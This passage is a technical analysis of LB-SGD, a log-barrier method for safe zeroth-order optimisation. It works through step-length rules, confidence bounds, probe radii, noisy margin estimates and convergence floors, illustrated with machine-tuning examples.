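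The condition also holds for every shorter step, so all the points on the line between x_t and x_{t+1} are feasible. The published proof uses this fact, which also matters in practice if a machine has to pass through the intermediate settings to reach the new one.

Suppose the measured margin is 0.5 and the confidence bound has a width of 0.1, so the lower bound on the margin is α = 0.4. Let θ = 1, M = 2 and L = 5. The Lipschitz rule allows a step of 0.4/10 = 0.04, while the LB-SGD rule allows 0.4/(2 + √0.8), or about 0.138. The LB-SGD step raises the constraint by at most 0.138 + 0.138² = 0.157, which is below the limit of α/2 = 0.2. The exact root, at which the rise could reach 0.2, is 0.171. The simpler LB-SGD formula therefore gives a step about a fifth shorter than the exact root, but still more than three times as long as the Lipschitz step.

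The benefit of the quadratic bound depends on the direction of the step. In the table, only the slope varies, while α = 0.4, M = 2 and L = 5 are fixed.

| Slope θ along the step | Lipschitz rule | LB-SGD rule | Most margin an LB-SGD step can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.447 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.138 | 0.157 |
| 3 | 0.040 | 0.058 | 0.177 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.185 |

The LB-SGD rule gains the most step length over the Lipschitz rule when the search moves parallel to the limit (θ = 0). In that direction, the gain grows as the margin α shrinks, because the LB-SGD length is √(α/M) while the Lipschitz length is proportional to α. When the step heads straight up the steepest possible slope, the Lipschitz rule allows a slightly longer step. Either rule is enough to keep the next point feasible, so a user who trusts both constants can take the longer of the two lengths for each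 constraint.

The quadratic bound fails for constraints with kinks. Suppose the constraint stays at −0.4 up to the current point and then rises with slope 5. The slope measured just before the kink is zero, so the LB-SGD rule with M = 2 allows a step of 0.447, which raises the constraint by 2.2. The Lipschitz step of 0.04 raises it by only 0.2. Neither rule guarantees safety if the constraint jumps. To explain why they assume continuity, Hinder and Ye give the example of a margin that equals 1 for x > 0 and −1 everywhere else. This margin is flat inside the feasible set, so even the smallest constants fit it, and measurements there cannot reveal the edge. A machine part that suddenly fails at some setting would behave the same way.

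### From measured values to a guarantee for the whole run

The method knows neither α_i nor θ_i exactly. LB-SGD averages n measurements at x_t and computes two bounds for each constraint. The lower bound on the margin is

α̲_i = ᾱ_i − σ_i(n)√(ln 1/δ),

where ᾱ_i is the average measured margin and σ_i(n) = σ_i/√n. The upper bound on the size of the slope is

θ̂_i = |measured slope along the step| + b̂_i + σ̂_i(n)√(ln 1/δ),

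where σ̂_i(n) is the noise of the averaged gradient and b̂_i bounds its systematic error. The permitted length increases with α_i and decreases with |θ_i|. Putting in a margin that is too low and a slope that is too high can therefore only shorten the step. If α̲_i is zero or negative, no step is possible without more measurements.

The halving rule completes the induction outlined in the first section. Suppose all the confidence bounds hold at all T steps. If all margins at x_t are positive, the computed step length is no greater than the true margins and slopes allow. Each margin at x_{t+1} is then at least half its value at x_t, and therefore still positive. Since all margins are positive at the safe start, every point up to x_T is feasible.

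The remaining risk is that some confidence bound fails. By the union bound (Boole's inequality), the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities. This holds even when the failures depend on one another, as they may here because each point depends on the noise at earlier ones. In their 2022 preprint, Usmanova and colleagues count m events per step and set δ = δ̂/(mT), which keeps the total failure probability over T steps to at most δ̂. For δ̂ = 0.05, two constraints and 1,000 steps, δ = 0.05/2,000 = 0.000025.

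This count is correct only if δ is the probability that either of the two bounds for a constraint fails. But the algorithm gives each bound its own failure probability δ, and safety depends on both. The union bound therefore has to cover m margins and m slopes at every step, or 4,000 estimates in all. With δ = 0.000025, their failure probabilities add up to 0.10, twice the target. The published version corrects this by using the count of 2m + 1 bounds per step given earlier, which makes δ 0.00001 here, although its proof still counts mT events. The extra bound, on the objective's gradient, affects only how fast the search converges, not safety.

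The correction widens the confidence bound only from 3.26σ(n) to 3.39σ(n), and going from 1,000 steps to a million widens it only to 4.29σ(n).

With zeroth-order feedback, the points the method probes around x_t to estimate gradients must also be feasible, so their distance from x_t needs a similar limit.

### Safety comes from the length, progress from the direction

The proof never uses the fact that g_t is the gradient of a barrier. Usmanova and colleagues note that the guarantee applies to any procedure that generates its points as x_t − γ_t g_t and respects the limit on γ_t. The direction could be the gradient of the plain objective, a random vector or the result of a faulty calculation. It may even depend on the same noisy measurements as the slope, because the bound on the gradient's error holds in every direction at once.

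A two-variable example shows why the barrier is needed. The task is to minimise −x_1 − x_2 subject to x_1 ≤ 10 and x_2 ≤ 1, starting from (0, 0). The solution is (10, 1). A search that follows only the objective raises both variables by the same amount. With the Lipschitz rule and L = 1, each step of maximum length reduces the margin of the second constraint by about 35 per cent. After ten steps this margin is 0.013, and the next step can be only 0.006 long. Every point is feasible, but the search converges to (1, 1), where x_1 is 9 units below its optimal value.

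With the barrier and η = 0.1, the x_2 components of the objective's gradient and the second constraint's barrier gradient cancel at x_2 = 0.9. The step direction there is parallel to the constraint boundary, so x_1 can keep increasing. The second constraint's margin stays near 0.1, so the Lipschitz rule still allows steps of 0.05. The LB-SGD rule allows steps of 0.32 if the user assumes M = 1, though the second cap on the step size may reduce them.

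The halving rule alone allows a margin to shrink from 0.5 to 0.0005 in ten steps. The barrier directs the search away from a limit before the steps become too small to be useful. Because the barrier sets the direction and the halving rule limits the step length, a poor estimate of the barrier's gradient can waste measurements without endangering the machine, provided the margins and slopes used to compute the step length are within their bounds.

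### What happens when a constant is too low

The guarantee depends on L or M, the noise levels and b̂_i, all of which the user supplies. The halving rule offers some protection against errors in L and M. With the Lipschitz rule, a step uses at most α/2 of margin if L is correct, and at most α if the true constant is twice the assumed one. Similarly, if the true M is twice the assumed one, the bound on the margin used at most doubles. As long as the true constant is less than twice the assumed one, every margin stays positive and the induction still works, but with a factor smaller than one half.

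If the true M is more than twice the assumed value, the effect depends on the direction of the step. In the worked case with θ = 1, a step of 0.138 can break the halving property if the true M exceeds about 6.5, but it can reach the limit only if M exceeds about 27, because most of the rise comes from the slope, which the method has measured. The quadratic bound helps most when θ = 0, but an error in M also matters most there, because all of the rise comes from curvature. The step is then 0.447, and a true M of 5 instead of 2 can raise the constraint by 0.5, which is more than the margin of 0.4.

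The simulation that Usmanova and colleagues used to test s0-LBM illustrates how large such errors can be. It models a turning process in which cutting speed and feed rate determine the production cost and the surface roughness, and the roughness may not exceed 0.7. They set L = 7 and M = 5, and none of the 20 noisy runs violated the limit. Their paper gives the roughness formula, so both constants can be checked against it. In their rescaled units, the slope reaches about 7.5 at the slow-speed edge of the feasible set, slightly more than L. The second derivative with respect to speed alone is 68, more than thirteen times M.

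The error in L does not matter for the step rule, because 7.5 is well below 14. The Lipschitz rule does not use M, though s0-LBM uses it to choose the number and spacing of its measurements. The LB-SGD rule with M = 5 would have no guarantee on this problem. Twenty clean runs are therefore weak evidence that the constants were valid.

Understating the noise level weakens the guarantee more. If the true σ is k times the assumed one, the failure probability of each bound rises from δ to δ^(1/k²). With δ = 0.00001 and the 5,000 bounds of the example above, an assumed σ that is 10 per cent too low raises the ceiling on the probability that some bound fails from 5 to about 45 per cent. If the assumed σ is half the true value, each bound can fail with probability up to 0.056, and the theorem no longer gives any guarantee for the run.

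The next point can still be feasible when the confidence bound fails. In the worked case, the step may use up 0.2 of the margin. If the slope and M are right, it can reach the limit only if the true margin is at most 0.2. The measured 0.5 would then be too high by at least 0.3, three times the width of the confidence bound. If the measured margin is 0.12, subtracting the bound leaves 0.02, of which the step may use 0.01, so an error of 0.11 is enough to reach the limit. The halving rule therefore absorbs errors well beyond the confidence bound when the current point is far from the limits, but almost none beyond it when the point is close.

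Taking more measurements reduces only random errors. The theory assumes that the average of the measured values tends to the true value. A temperature sensor that always reads 10 °C too low violates this assumption, and averaging 25 readings only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong margin.

### Finding the constants

One response is to choose large values for the constants, which shortens the step less for M than for L. In the worked case, raising L from 5 to 20 cuts the Lipschitz step from 0.04 to 0.01. Raising M from 2 to 8 cuts the LB-SGD step only from 0.138 to 0.106, because M enters the formula through a square root and alongside the measured slope.

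Usmanova and colleagues also argue that M is easier to estimate than L. L can depend strongly on the size of the feasible set, and for functions modelled by neural networks with smooth activations, they think M can be estimated but see no clear way to obtain a proper L. In the turning example, however, the assumed L was nearly right and the assumed M was far too low. M in that example changes with the units used for the cutting speed and is easy to misjudge after rescaling.

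Usmanova and colleagues refer to two lines of work on estimating the constants but build neither into LB-SGD. They cite Vaswani and colleagues (2021) for problem-adaptive techniques, and Fazlyab and colleagues (2019), who study the Lipschitz constants of neural networks, for efficient estimation. A bound computed for a network is guaranteed only for that network, so if the network is a model of a machine, the user still has to know how far the machine's slopes and curvature can differ from the model's.

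Hinder and Ye mention that a line search, which tries a step and shortens it if the result is bad, spares the user from tuning Lipschitz constants and converges faster in practice. Safe search cannot use a line search on the constraints because the trial steps may be infeasible. Adapting M during the run helps when the slope between two feasible points changes faster than M allows. As with L, however, measurements can show that a value is wrong but cannot confirm it for regions the search has not visited.

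## Estimating the barrier gradient from noisy, safe measurements

The step rule needs the slope of every constraint, and the barrier's direction also needs the gradient of the objective. With zeroth-order feedback, such as thermometer readings, LB-SGD has to estimate all these gradients from noisy values measured at and around the current point.

### Gradients from random probes

Usmanova and colleagues draw a direction s at random from the unit sphere, the set of all vectors of length 1, and take a measurement at the probe x + νs, where ν is a small radius. The change in f_i between x and the probe, divided by ν, approximates the slope of f_i in the direction s. Averaging over n independent directions gives the gradient estimate

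G_i = (d/(nν)) Σ_j [F_i(x + νs_j) − F_i(x)] s_j.

The factor d compensates for measuring the change in f_i along only one direction s. If f_i is linear with gradient g, the difference between the two values is ν⟨g, s⟩, and the average of ⟨g, s⟩s over the sphere is g/d. The average of the n measurements at x is also the estimate of the margin.

When f_i curves, G_i can be biased. The average of G_i is the gradient of a smoothed function, whose value at each point is the mean of f_i over a ball of radius ν. In one dimension, s is 1 or −1, and the average of G_i is (f_i(x + ν) − f_i(x − ν))/(2ν), the slope between two points on either side of x. The bias is at most νM. It is zero for a quadratic because the errors in opposite directions cancel, but a user who doesn't know the shape of f_i has to allow for the full bound.

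The random error of G_i has three sources, and the bound on its mean square has a term for each:

(3/n)(d‖∇f_i(x)‖² + d²M²ν²/4) + 4d²σ²/(nν²).

The first two terms come from the random choice of directions, and the last comes from sensor noise. Dividing by ν turns an error of σ in a measured value into an error of σ/ν in the slope, so a small radius magnifies the noise, while a large one increases the bias. The table shows this tradeoff for d = 2, M = 2, σ = 0.1 and 100 pairs of measurements, each with one measurement at x and one at a probe.

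| Radius ν | Largest bias, νM | Sensor noise, 2dσ/(ν√n) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 4.00 | 4.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.08 |

If the gradient has length 1, the smallest sum is more than half that length. Even with the best radius for each n, the sum is proportional to 1/n^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many pairs of measurements.

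An alternative is to probe one coordinate at a time. For a linear function and a perfect sensor, d probes along the coordinate axes give the exact gradient, whereas random directions in 100 dimensions need about 9,900 probes to reduce the error to 10 per cent. When sensor noise dominates, both methods give the same error for the same number of probes. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that coordinate probing needs fewer samples, but they prefer random directions on the sphere because these work with any number of probes, while coordinate probing needs a multiple of d.

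### Every probe has to be feasible

Since a probe is a real trial, the quadratic upper bound behind the step rule has to limit the radius as well:

ν ≤ α_i/(2‖∇f_i(x)‖ + √(α_i M_i)) for every constraint i,

with the lower confidence bound in place of α_i. The formula uses the full length of the gradient because s can point anywhere, including straight at the limit. Within this radius every point of the ball around x is feasible, so one set of confidence bounds covers all the probes, and taking a million probes instead of ten adds nothing to the probability of a violation. The measurements at x have to come first, since they determine how far away the probes may be.

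The formula depends on the gradient's length, which the probes are supposed to measure. The user can replace it with the Lipschitz constant L, but this shrinks the permitted radius. In the worked case from the previous section, with a gradient of length 1 and L = 5, the radius falls from 0.138 to 0.037, and keeping the sensor noise in the estimate unchanged then takes about 14 times as many measurements. After the first step, the previous gradient estimate gives a better bound, because the gradient can have changed by at most M times the distance moved.

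Near a limit, safety and accuracy conflict. In the table's example, at a margin of 0.4, the safe radius almost equals the best one. At a margin of 0.1, the safe radius is only 0.041, and matching the sensor noise of 0.28 takes 1,200 pairs instead of 100. At a margin of 0.01, it takes about 92,000. The convergence proof restricts the radius ν further to keep the bias small. The published rule also caps ν at α_i/(2mM_iR), where R bounds the distance between feasible points, and at η/(2mM_0). For α = 0.4, M = 2, one constraint and R = 2, the first cap is 0.05, well below the safe radius of 0.138.

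Many analyses of zeroth-order methods draw s from a Gaussian distribution instead of the sphere. Usmanova and colleagues reject this because a Gaussian vector can have any length, so a probe can land arbitrarily far from x. In two dimensions, if ν is a third of the safe radius, each probe has a 1.1 per cent chance of falling outside the certified safe ball, and 100 probes have a 67 per cent chance of including at least one that does. A user could cut ν to a sixth of the safe radius and include the remaining risk, about 1.5 in 100 million per probe, in the total failure probability. But the estimate would then need 18 times as many measurements as sphere sampling at the full radius to reach the same level of sensor noise. Sphere sampling is also easy to implement, because dividing a Gaussian vector by its length gives a uniform point on the sphere.

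### One-point and two-point feedback

LB-SGD subtracts one value from another, but it assumes only one-point feedback, where each value has its own disturbance. Under two-point feedback, the two values share the same disturbance. These terms are easy to confuse with one-point and two-point estimators, which differ in how many values the formula uses.

A one-point estimator drops the subtraction and averages (d/ν)F_i(x + νs)s. Its mean is the same, because the subtracted value is multiplied by directions that average to zero, but its scatter is much larger. Suppose the temperature is 20 °C below the limit and changes by at most 5 °C per unit of distance, with d = 2 and ν = 0.1. Even with a perfect sensor, each term of the one-point estimator has a length between 390 and 410, compared with at most 10 for the difference estimator. Most of the one-point terms' length cancels only when many directions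 are averaged.

Two-point feedback cancels a shared additive disturbance, so the user can make ν tiny without magnifying noise. A tiny ν also makes the bias negligible, leaving only the error from the random choice of directions. With d = 2 and M, σ and the gradient's length all equal to 1, the error bound above gives 600 pairs for an error of 0.1 and 60,000 for an error of 0.01. Under one-point feedback, with ν equal to the target error, the sensor noise alone raises these counts to 160,000 and 1.6 billion.

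Simulators can provide two-point feedback by running both settings with the same random seed. *High-Probability Last-Iterate Guarantees for Two-Point Gaussian Zeroth-Order Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ye, 2026) equates this with common random numbers in simulation optimisation. A grinding machine, however, cannot reproduce the sensor error from the previous insert. Two-point feedback is therefore easiest to get in a simulator, where safe search is least necessary because violations do no harm.

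Even where it is available, it solves only part of the problem. A barrier method also needs the margin itself, and a disturbance that cancels in the difference between two measurements still affects each measurement.

### Dividing by a noisy margin

LB-SGD estimates the barrier's gradient as

g = G_0 + η Σ G_i/ᾱ_i,

where ᾱ_i is the average measured margin. Each constraint's term is one noisy quantity divided by another. Suppose the true margin is 0.1 and the measured one is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15. The measurement is right on average, but its reciprocal is 20 or 6.7, with a mean of 13.3 instead of 10. The estimated push away from the limit is then a third too strong on average, even if the gradient in the numerator is exact.

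If the true margin is 0.1, a measured margin of 0.001 makes the barrier's push a hundred times too strong, and a measured margin of −0.01 reverses the push, so that it points towards the limit. Such an estimate is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. With Gaussian noise, 1/ᾱ_i has no finite mean, because measured margins near zero are too likely. Usmanova and colleagues state a bound on the average error of g, but under Gaussian noise this can only be an approximation for small errors. Their convergence proof avoids the problem by using a different bound, which holds with high probability.

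To see where that bound comes from, split the error of one term into two parts:

G/ᾱ − ∇f/α = (G − ∇f)/α + G(α − ᾱ)/(αᾱ).

Multiplying by η turns the first part into the gradient error times η/α. In the second part, G has length at most about L, and ᾱ is close to α when the measurements are good, so the margin error is multiplied by about Lη/α². For η = 0.1 and L = 1, the two factors are as follows.

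| Margin α | Factor on a gradient error, η/α | Factor on a margin error, η/α² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1,000 |

A barrier method cannot avoid small margins when the solution lies on the boundary. At the barrier's minimum, η/α_i is the multiplier of constraint i, so if that constraint limits the solution, its margin α_i is proportional to η.

### How many measurements one step takes

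The search aims for a point where the barrier's gradient has length at most η, so the error in the gradient estimate must also be of order η or smaller. When a constraint's margin is η, an error in the constraint's gradient carries over to the barrier gradient at full size and can be at most about η, while an error in the margin is multiplied by 1/η and can be at most about η². Averaging n measurements gives an error of about σ/√n, so reducing the margin error to η² takes about σ²/η⁴ measurements.

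| η | Margin near the solution | Accuracy required of the margin | Measurements per step with σ = L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100,000,000 |

With first-order feedback, estimating the gradients takes far fewer measurements than estimating the margins. An accuracy of η takes about 1/η² measurements, which is 100 for η = 0.1 and 10,000 for η = 0.01. With zeroth-order feedback, the gradients take at least as many measurements as the margins. The radius ν has to be of order η, so the sensor noise in the gradient estimate is about dσ/(η√n) after n measurements, and reducing it to η takes about d²σ²/η⁴ measurements.

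These figures depend heavily on the noise level. Suppose the sensor noise is σ = 5 °C. Measuring the margin in units of 20 °C gives σ = 0.25, and the other constants stay at 1. With η = 0.1, the search settles about 2 °C below the limit, and this margin must be estimated to within 0.2 °C, which takes 625 readings per step. With η = 0.01, the margin is 0.2 °C and the required accuracy is 0.002 °C, which takes 6.25 million readings per step. The grinding search by Maier and colleagues, which did not have to keep its trials safe, needed twelve trials in total. In one simulation by Usmanova and colleagues, the noise was only σ = 0.001, and one or two value measurements per step were enough in practice. At that noise level, the simple formula gives one measurement per step for η = 0.1 and 100 for η = 0.01.

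For non-convex problems, the proof requires σ/√n to be at most α²/(4(3m + 2)L√(ln 1/δ)). With one constraint, σ = L = 1, δ = 0.00001 and a margin α of 0.1, this comes to about 46 million measurements per step instead of 10,000.

Most of this effort goes into making the step direction accurate. A safe step exists as long as the margin's confidence bound is narrower than the margin. With the same constants, 4,600 measurements make the bound half as wide as the margin, and this number grows only as 1/α² as the margin shrinks. Stopping at 4,600 preserves the safety guarantee, provided the slopes also have valid bounds, but the step direction may be poor.

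The required accuracy also depends on the current margin, not only on η. At a margin of 0.5 with constants of 1, the estimate needs about 1/0.5⁴ = 16 measurements of the value rather than 10,000. LB-SGD as published uses the same n at every step for a given η. Choosing n from the measured margin would save many trials in the interior of the feasible set, but the method would still need large batches near a limit.

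### Truncating small margins

In their experiments, Usmanova and colleagues replace any measured margin below a small threshold a with a before dividing by it. This keeps the push pointing away from the limit and caps its strength. With a = 0.05, a reading of −0.01 counts as 0.05, and a reading of 0.2 is unchanged. If the true margin is smaller than a, the push is too weak. For example, it has only 40 per cent of the correct strength at a true margin of 0.02.

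The safety theorem holds for any direction g, so it covers truncating the readings used to compute g, but it does not automatically cover truncating those used to compute the step length. Suppose the true margin is 0.005, the reading is −0.01 and the confidence bound has a width of 0.02. The correct lower bound is −0.03, which permits no step. If the method first truncates the reading to 0.05, the lower bound becomes 0.03. The halving rule then allows a step that could reduce the margin by 0.015, more than the 0.005 available, so the next trial can violate the limit.

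The paper uses the same symbol for the truncated margin and for the average that enters the lower bound, so a programmer could easily compute the bound from the truncated margin, which is unsafe. The simpler fix is to compute the step length and the probe radius from the untruncated reading. The other is to set *a* to at most the width of the confidence bound. A truncated reading then always gives a lower bound of zero or less, and the method takes no step until it has more measurements.

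Truncation need not affect convergence either. The convergence proof shows that, with high probability, measured margins stay above a fixed multiple of η, so truncation almost never takes effect if the truncation threshold a is below that level.

### Results without constraints

Three 2026 manuscripts by one author, two of them versions of the same paper, show how much cheaper reliable zeroth-order search can be without limits to respect. Ye (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Random Zeroth-Order Gradient Descent*, studies a method that measures at two points per step, x + νu and x − νu, with a Gaussian direction u. The objective is smooth and strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards at least as fast as a quadratic with a known constant μ > 0. If the measurements are exact and ν is small enough, the objective comes within ε of its minimum with probability at least 1 − δ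 after

T = (16dM/μ) log(2Δ/ε) + 8 log(3/δ)

steps, where Δ is the initial distance from the minimum value. For d = 10, M/μ = 10 and a thousandfold reduction of Δ, the first term is about 12,160 steps. The second is 33 steps for δ = 0.05 and 119 for δ = 0.000001, so near-certainty costs almost nothing extra.

Earlier analyses mostly bounded the average result over many runs. Markov's inequality can convert such a bound into one that holds for a single run with probability at least 1 − δ, but it multiplies the bound by 1/δ, which is a thousand when δ = 0.001. Ye proves a single-run bound directly. No individual step is reliable, because a random direction may be almost perpendicular to the gradient, and the step then makes almost no progress. In high dimensions, about 8 per cent of steps make less than a hundredth of the average progress. The proof therefore adds up the progress over many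 steps, so that the good directions make up for the bad ones.

With noisy measurements, the last-iterate paper shows that the gap between the objective value at the final point and the minimum shrinks in proportion to d/T with high probability, up to logarithmic factors. The June version requires at least 16 log(6T/δ) dimensions, which is 224 for T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. Ye lowers this requirement to two dimensions in the July version, but the bound then includes an extra factor that is small only under a further condition on the step sizes.

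The Gaussian directions are the easiest part of this work to adapt to safe search, because the argument about progress depends only on the angle between u and the gradient, and that angle has the same distribution for directions drawn uniformly from the sphere. The noise model is a bigger obstacle. Ye assumes two-point feedback and notes in the July version that additive noise in the function values would need separate estimates. The proofs also require one smoothness constant for the whole space, but the barrier's curvature is unbounded near a constraint boundary and the barrier is undefined beyond it.

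Progress can be assessed in total over many steps, but safety must hold at every step because a later feasible trial does not undo a violation. Even if a new proof allowed LB-SGD to use less accurate step directions, it would still need a valid lower bound on the margin at each step.

Such a proof would also have to handle the bias from dividing by a noisy margin. Ye's analysis of noisy measurements depends on errors that average to zero, which can cancel over a long run, but this bias makes the estimated push too strong on average and does not cancel. For small margin errors, the mean of 1/ᾱ exceeds 1/α by about σ²/(nα³). At a margin of η, with L = 1, this shifts the barrier's gradient by σ²/(nη²), which stays below η only if n is at least σ²/η³. For σ = 1 and η = 0.1, that is 1,000 measurements per step instead of 10,000. Cancellation could therefore reduce the batch, but not to a single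 pair of measurements without a correction for the bias.

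## Keeping a distance from the boundary, and what convergence costs

LB-SGD's safety guarantee holds even if the search makes no progress. If a margin keeps shrinking, the permitted steps shrink with it, and the search can stall far from any solution. This happened at (1, 1) in the two-variable example when the search followed only the objective.

To prove that LB-SGD converges, Usmanova and colleagues show that, with high probability, no margin falls below cη during the run, where c is a positive constant independent of η. This floor keeps the step size at or above Cη, for a second constant C, so every step makes some minimum progress. Hinder and Ye proved convergence without stating a floor, but they assumed exact values and gradients. With noisy measurements, an error in the margin is multiplied by about η/α², which would have no upper limit without a floor.

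### A way out near every limit

The floor depends on the extended MFCQ, short for Mangasarian–Fromovitz constraint qualification. The classic version applies only at a local minimum, where it requires a direction that leads away from every limit the minimum touches. The extended version covers all feasible points near the boundary, since the search may pass through any of them. It requires two numbers, ρ between 0 and β/2 and l > 0, such that at every feasible x some direction u of length 1 satisfies

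⟨u, ∇α_i(x)⟩ > l for every constraint i with α_i(x) ≤ ρ.

A short move along u then increases every small margin at a rate above l. The proof also requires η ≤ ρ.

The condition can fail when the feasible region is shaped like an hourglass on its side, with two wide chambers joined by a narrow neck whose upper and lower walls are separate constraints. In the middle of the neck, any move away from one wall leads towards the other. If both margins there are 0.01, the condition fails for ρ = 0.05. It can still hold for ρ = 0.005, because no point is within 0.005 of both walls, but the user must then choose η no larger than 0.005. If the walls touch, no ρ works. A user who does not know the constraints cannot tell in advance how narrow the narrowest neck is.

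A single constraint meets the condition only if its slope stays away from zero near the limit, so Usmanova and colleagues are not quite right to remark that the condition holds by definition in that case. One counterexample is minimising −x subject to (x − 1)³ ≤ 0. The feasible set is x ≤ 1, as in the earlier one-variable example, but the slope of the constraint is zero at the limit. The barrier minimum lies at x = 1 − 3η, where the margin is 27η³. For η = 0.01 this is 0.000027, and its ratio to η falls towards zero as η shrinks, so no fixed c can work. In the paper on ZeLoBa, the earlier method for constraints with kinks, Usmanova and colleagues explicitly assume that the gradient of the combined constraint has a length of at least some F > 0 near the boundary.

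For convex problems, the safe start supplies the direction. Suppose constraint i has a margin of at most ρ at x. A convex function never lies below its tangents, so

f_i(x_0) ≥ f_i(x) + ⟨∇f_i(x), x_0 − x⟩.

Written in terms of margins, this becomes

⟨∇α_i(x), x_0 − x⟩ ≥ α_i(x_0) − α_i(x) ≥ β − ρ.

Because x is at most R from x_0, moving straight back towards the safe start increases every small margin at a rate of at least (β − ρ)/R. Every convex problem with a safe start therefore satisfies the extended MFCQ, and a start with a larger β gives a larger l. For example, if the temperature is convex in the feed rate, the feasible range is 30 mm/min wide and the start is 20 °C below the limit, then the rate is at least 0.33 °C per mm/min for ρ = 10 °C. With the assumed L of 5 °C per mm/min, l/L is about 0.07. The ratio from this proof cannot exceed 0.5, because some limit always lies within R/2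 of the start, so β is at most LR/2.

### Curvature and the second cap on the step size

Besides the halving rule, LB-SGD caps the step size at 1/M̂_2, where M̂_2 bounds the barrier's curvature along the step. The curvature is unbounded over the whole feasible set because it tends to infinity near the boundary, but it is bounded along a single step because the halving rule keeps every margin above half its value at the start of the step.

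At a point y on the step, the curvature in the direction of the step is at most

M_0 + η Σ M_i/α_i(y) + η Σ θ_i(y)²/α_i(y)²,

where θ_i(y) is the slope of f_i in that direction. Replacing α_i(y) by α_i/2, half the margin at the start of the step, at most doubles the first sum and quadruples the second. The slope changes by at most M_i times the step length, and the LB-SGD rule keeps this change below √(α_i M_i). Since (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², the curvature is at most

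M_2 = M_0 + 10η Σ M_i/α_i + 8η Σ θ_i²/α_i².

M̂_2 is the same formula with the lower confidence bounds on the margins and the upper bounds on the slopes.

A gradient step lowers a function only if it is short enough for the curvature. With an exact gradient g, a step size γ of at most 1/M_2 lowers the barrier by at least half of γ‖g‖². In the one-variable example (minimise −x subject to x ≤ 1, with η = 0.1), the halving rule alone left the search moving around the barrier minimum. With 1/M_2 as a second cap on the step size and exact measurements, the margin goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.25, 0.203, 0.177 and 0.160, and then approaches 0.1 without falling below it.

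The cap is tightest when a step points directly at a nearby limit. At a margin of η, the last term of M_2 is then about 8L²/η, which limits the step size to roughly η/(8L²). For a step parallel to the limit, θ_i = 0 and only the term 10M_i remains, which does not grow as η shrinks. In the two-variable example, where the search runs along the limit x_2 ≤ 1 at a margin of 0.1, the halving rule allowed steps of 0.32 for M = 1, and the second cap shortens them to about 0.09.

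### Why the smallest margins stop shrinking

The proof of the floor divides the estimated barrier gradient by η, splits the result into A + B, and compares the two parts. A is the exact sum of ∇f_i/α_i over the constraints whose margins are at most η. B contains everything else: the objective's gradient divided by η, the terms for constraints with larger margins, and all the measurement errors.

The sum of −log α_i over the small margins has the gradient A, and LB-SGD moves x by −γη(A + B). With γ at most 1/M_2, the curvature bound shows that this sum changes by at most

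(γη/2)(‖B‖² − ‖A‖²).

When A is at least as long as B, the sum cannot increase, which means that the product of the small margins cannot decrease.

The extended MFCQ makes A long near the boundary. Each small margin contributes at least l/α_i in the direction given by −u, and these contributions add up instead of cancelling, so ‖A‖ is at least l divided by the smallest margin. The length of B is at most (2m + 1)L/η. The objective accounts for L/η of this. Each constraint with a margin above η adds at most 2L/η, as its measured margin is at least half the true one, and large enough batches hold the errors from each remaining constraint to 2L/η as well. A is therefore at least as long as B once the smallest margin is below c̄η, where

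c̄ = l/(L(2m + 1)).

With one constraint and l/L = 0.5, c̄ is 1/6. A margin just above η/6 can still halve in one step, to about η/12, but it cannot shrink further from there. The published constant is 1/48, a quarter of 1/12, partly because it refers to the lower confidence bound, which may be only half the true margin.

With several constraints, a single margin can keep shrinking. Where two limits meet in a sharp corner, a step away from the nearer one can lead towards the other. Such a step might raise one margin from 0.001 to 0.0015 and lower the other from 0.01 to 0.007, so that their product rises slightly. The proof therefore uses the product of the margins, but this gives only weak control over each one. Suppose η is 0.1 and five margins are all 0.01. If four of them grow to 0.2, the fifth can fall to about 0.00000006 without reducing the product.

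The proof allows for this worst case. When the smallest margin first drops below c̄η, each small margin is still at least c̄η/2. The others can grow to at most 2η before they no longer count as small. Combining these limits gives

c = ½ (l/(4L(2m + 1)))^m.

### From one constraint to five

The exponent m makes the floor fall extremely fast. The table assumes l/L = 0.5, the most favourable ratio the convex argument can give. Its last column shows how the total number of measurements depends on c. The batch size grows as 1/c⁴, as shown in a proof in the 2022 preprint by Usmanova and colleagues, and the bound on the number of steps grows roughly as 1/c².

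| Constraints m | c | Guaranteed margin for η = 0.1 | 1/c⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.0021 | 10¹⁰ |
| 2 | 0.00031 | 0.000031 | 10²¹ |
| 3 | 0.0000028 | 0.00000028 | 10³³ |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁶⁰ |

If one unit of margin is 20 °C, the guarantee for five constraints is that the machine stays at least two ten-billionths of a degree below the limit, a difference too small for any thermometer to measure. The safety theorem does not use c, so it is as strong for five constraints as for one. The convergence theorems also remain true, but with more than one or two constraints they give no usable estimate of how long a search will take. The usual notation hides this because it treats m as fixed and omits constant factors from rates such as ε⁻⁷.

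The exponential probably comes from the proof and not from the method. At the barrier's minimum the forces balance, and the same comparison of A with the remaining forces shows that every margin there is at least ηl/(mL). For five constraints and l/L = 0.5 this is 0.1η, about a billion times the floor for the whole search. Margins near that floor could therefore arise only on the way to the minimum. They do not arise in the two-variable example, because each constraint involves its own variable. With exact measurements, each margin there starts to grow as soon as it falls below η, regardless of the other.

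ZeLoBa has a floor that does not depend on m, because it replaces all the constraints with their maximum and so has only one margin to protect. Usmanova and colleagues prove that this margin stays above Cη with

C = F²/(8L² + 4F²),

where F is the minimum gradient length mentioned above. For F/L = 0.5, C is 0.028. The extended MFCQ gives an F of roughly l, because near the boundary the gradient of the smoothed maximum averages gradients that all have a component of at least l in the same direction. The two floors thus rest on similar assumptions, but one is 0.028η for five constraints and the other 10⁻¹⁰η. ZeLoBa's drawback is that a maximum has kinks, and smoothing them slows the search. Its measurement bound grows faster as η shrinks than LB-SGD's does, but none of its constants is exponential in m, so for many constraints it is the better bound at any realistic accuracy.

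### Counting steps and measurements

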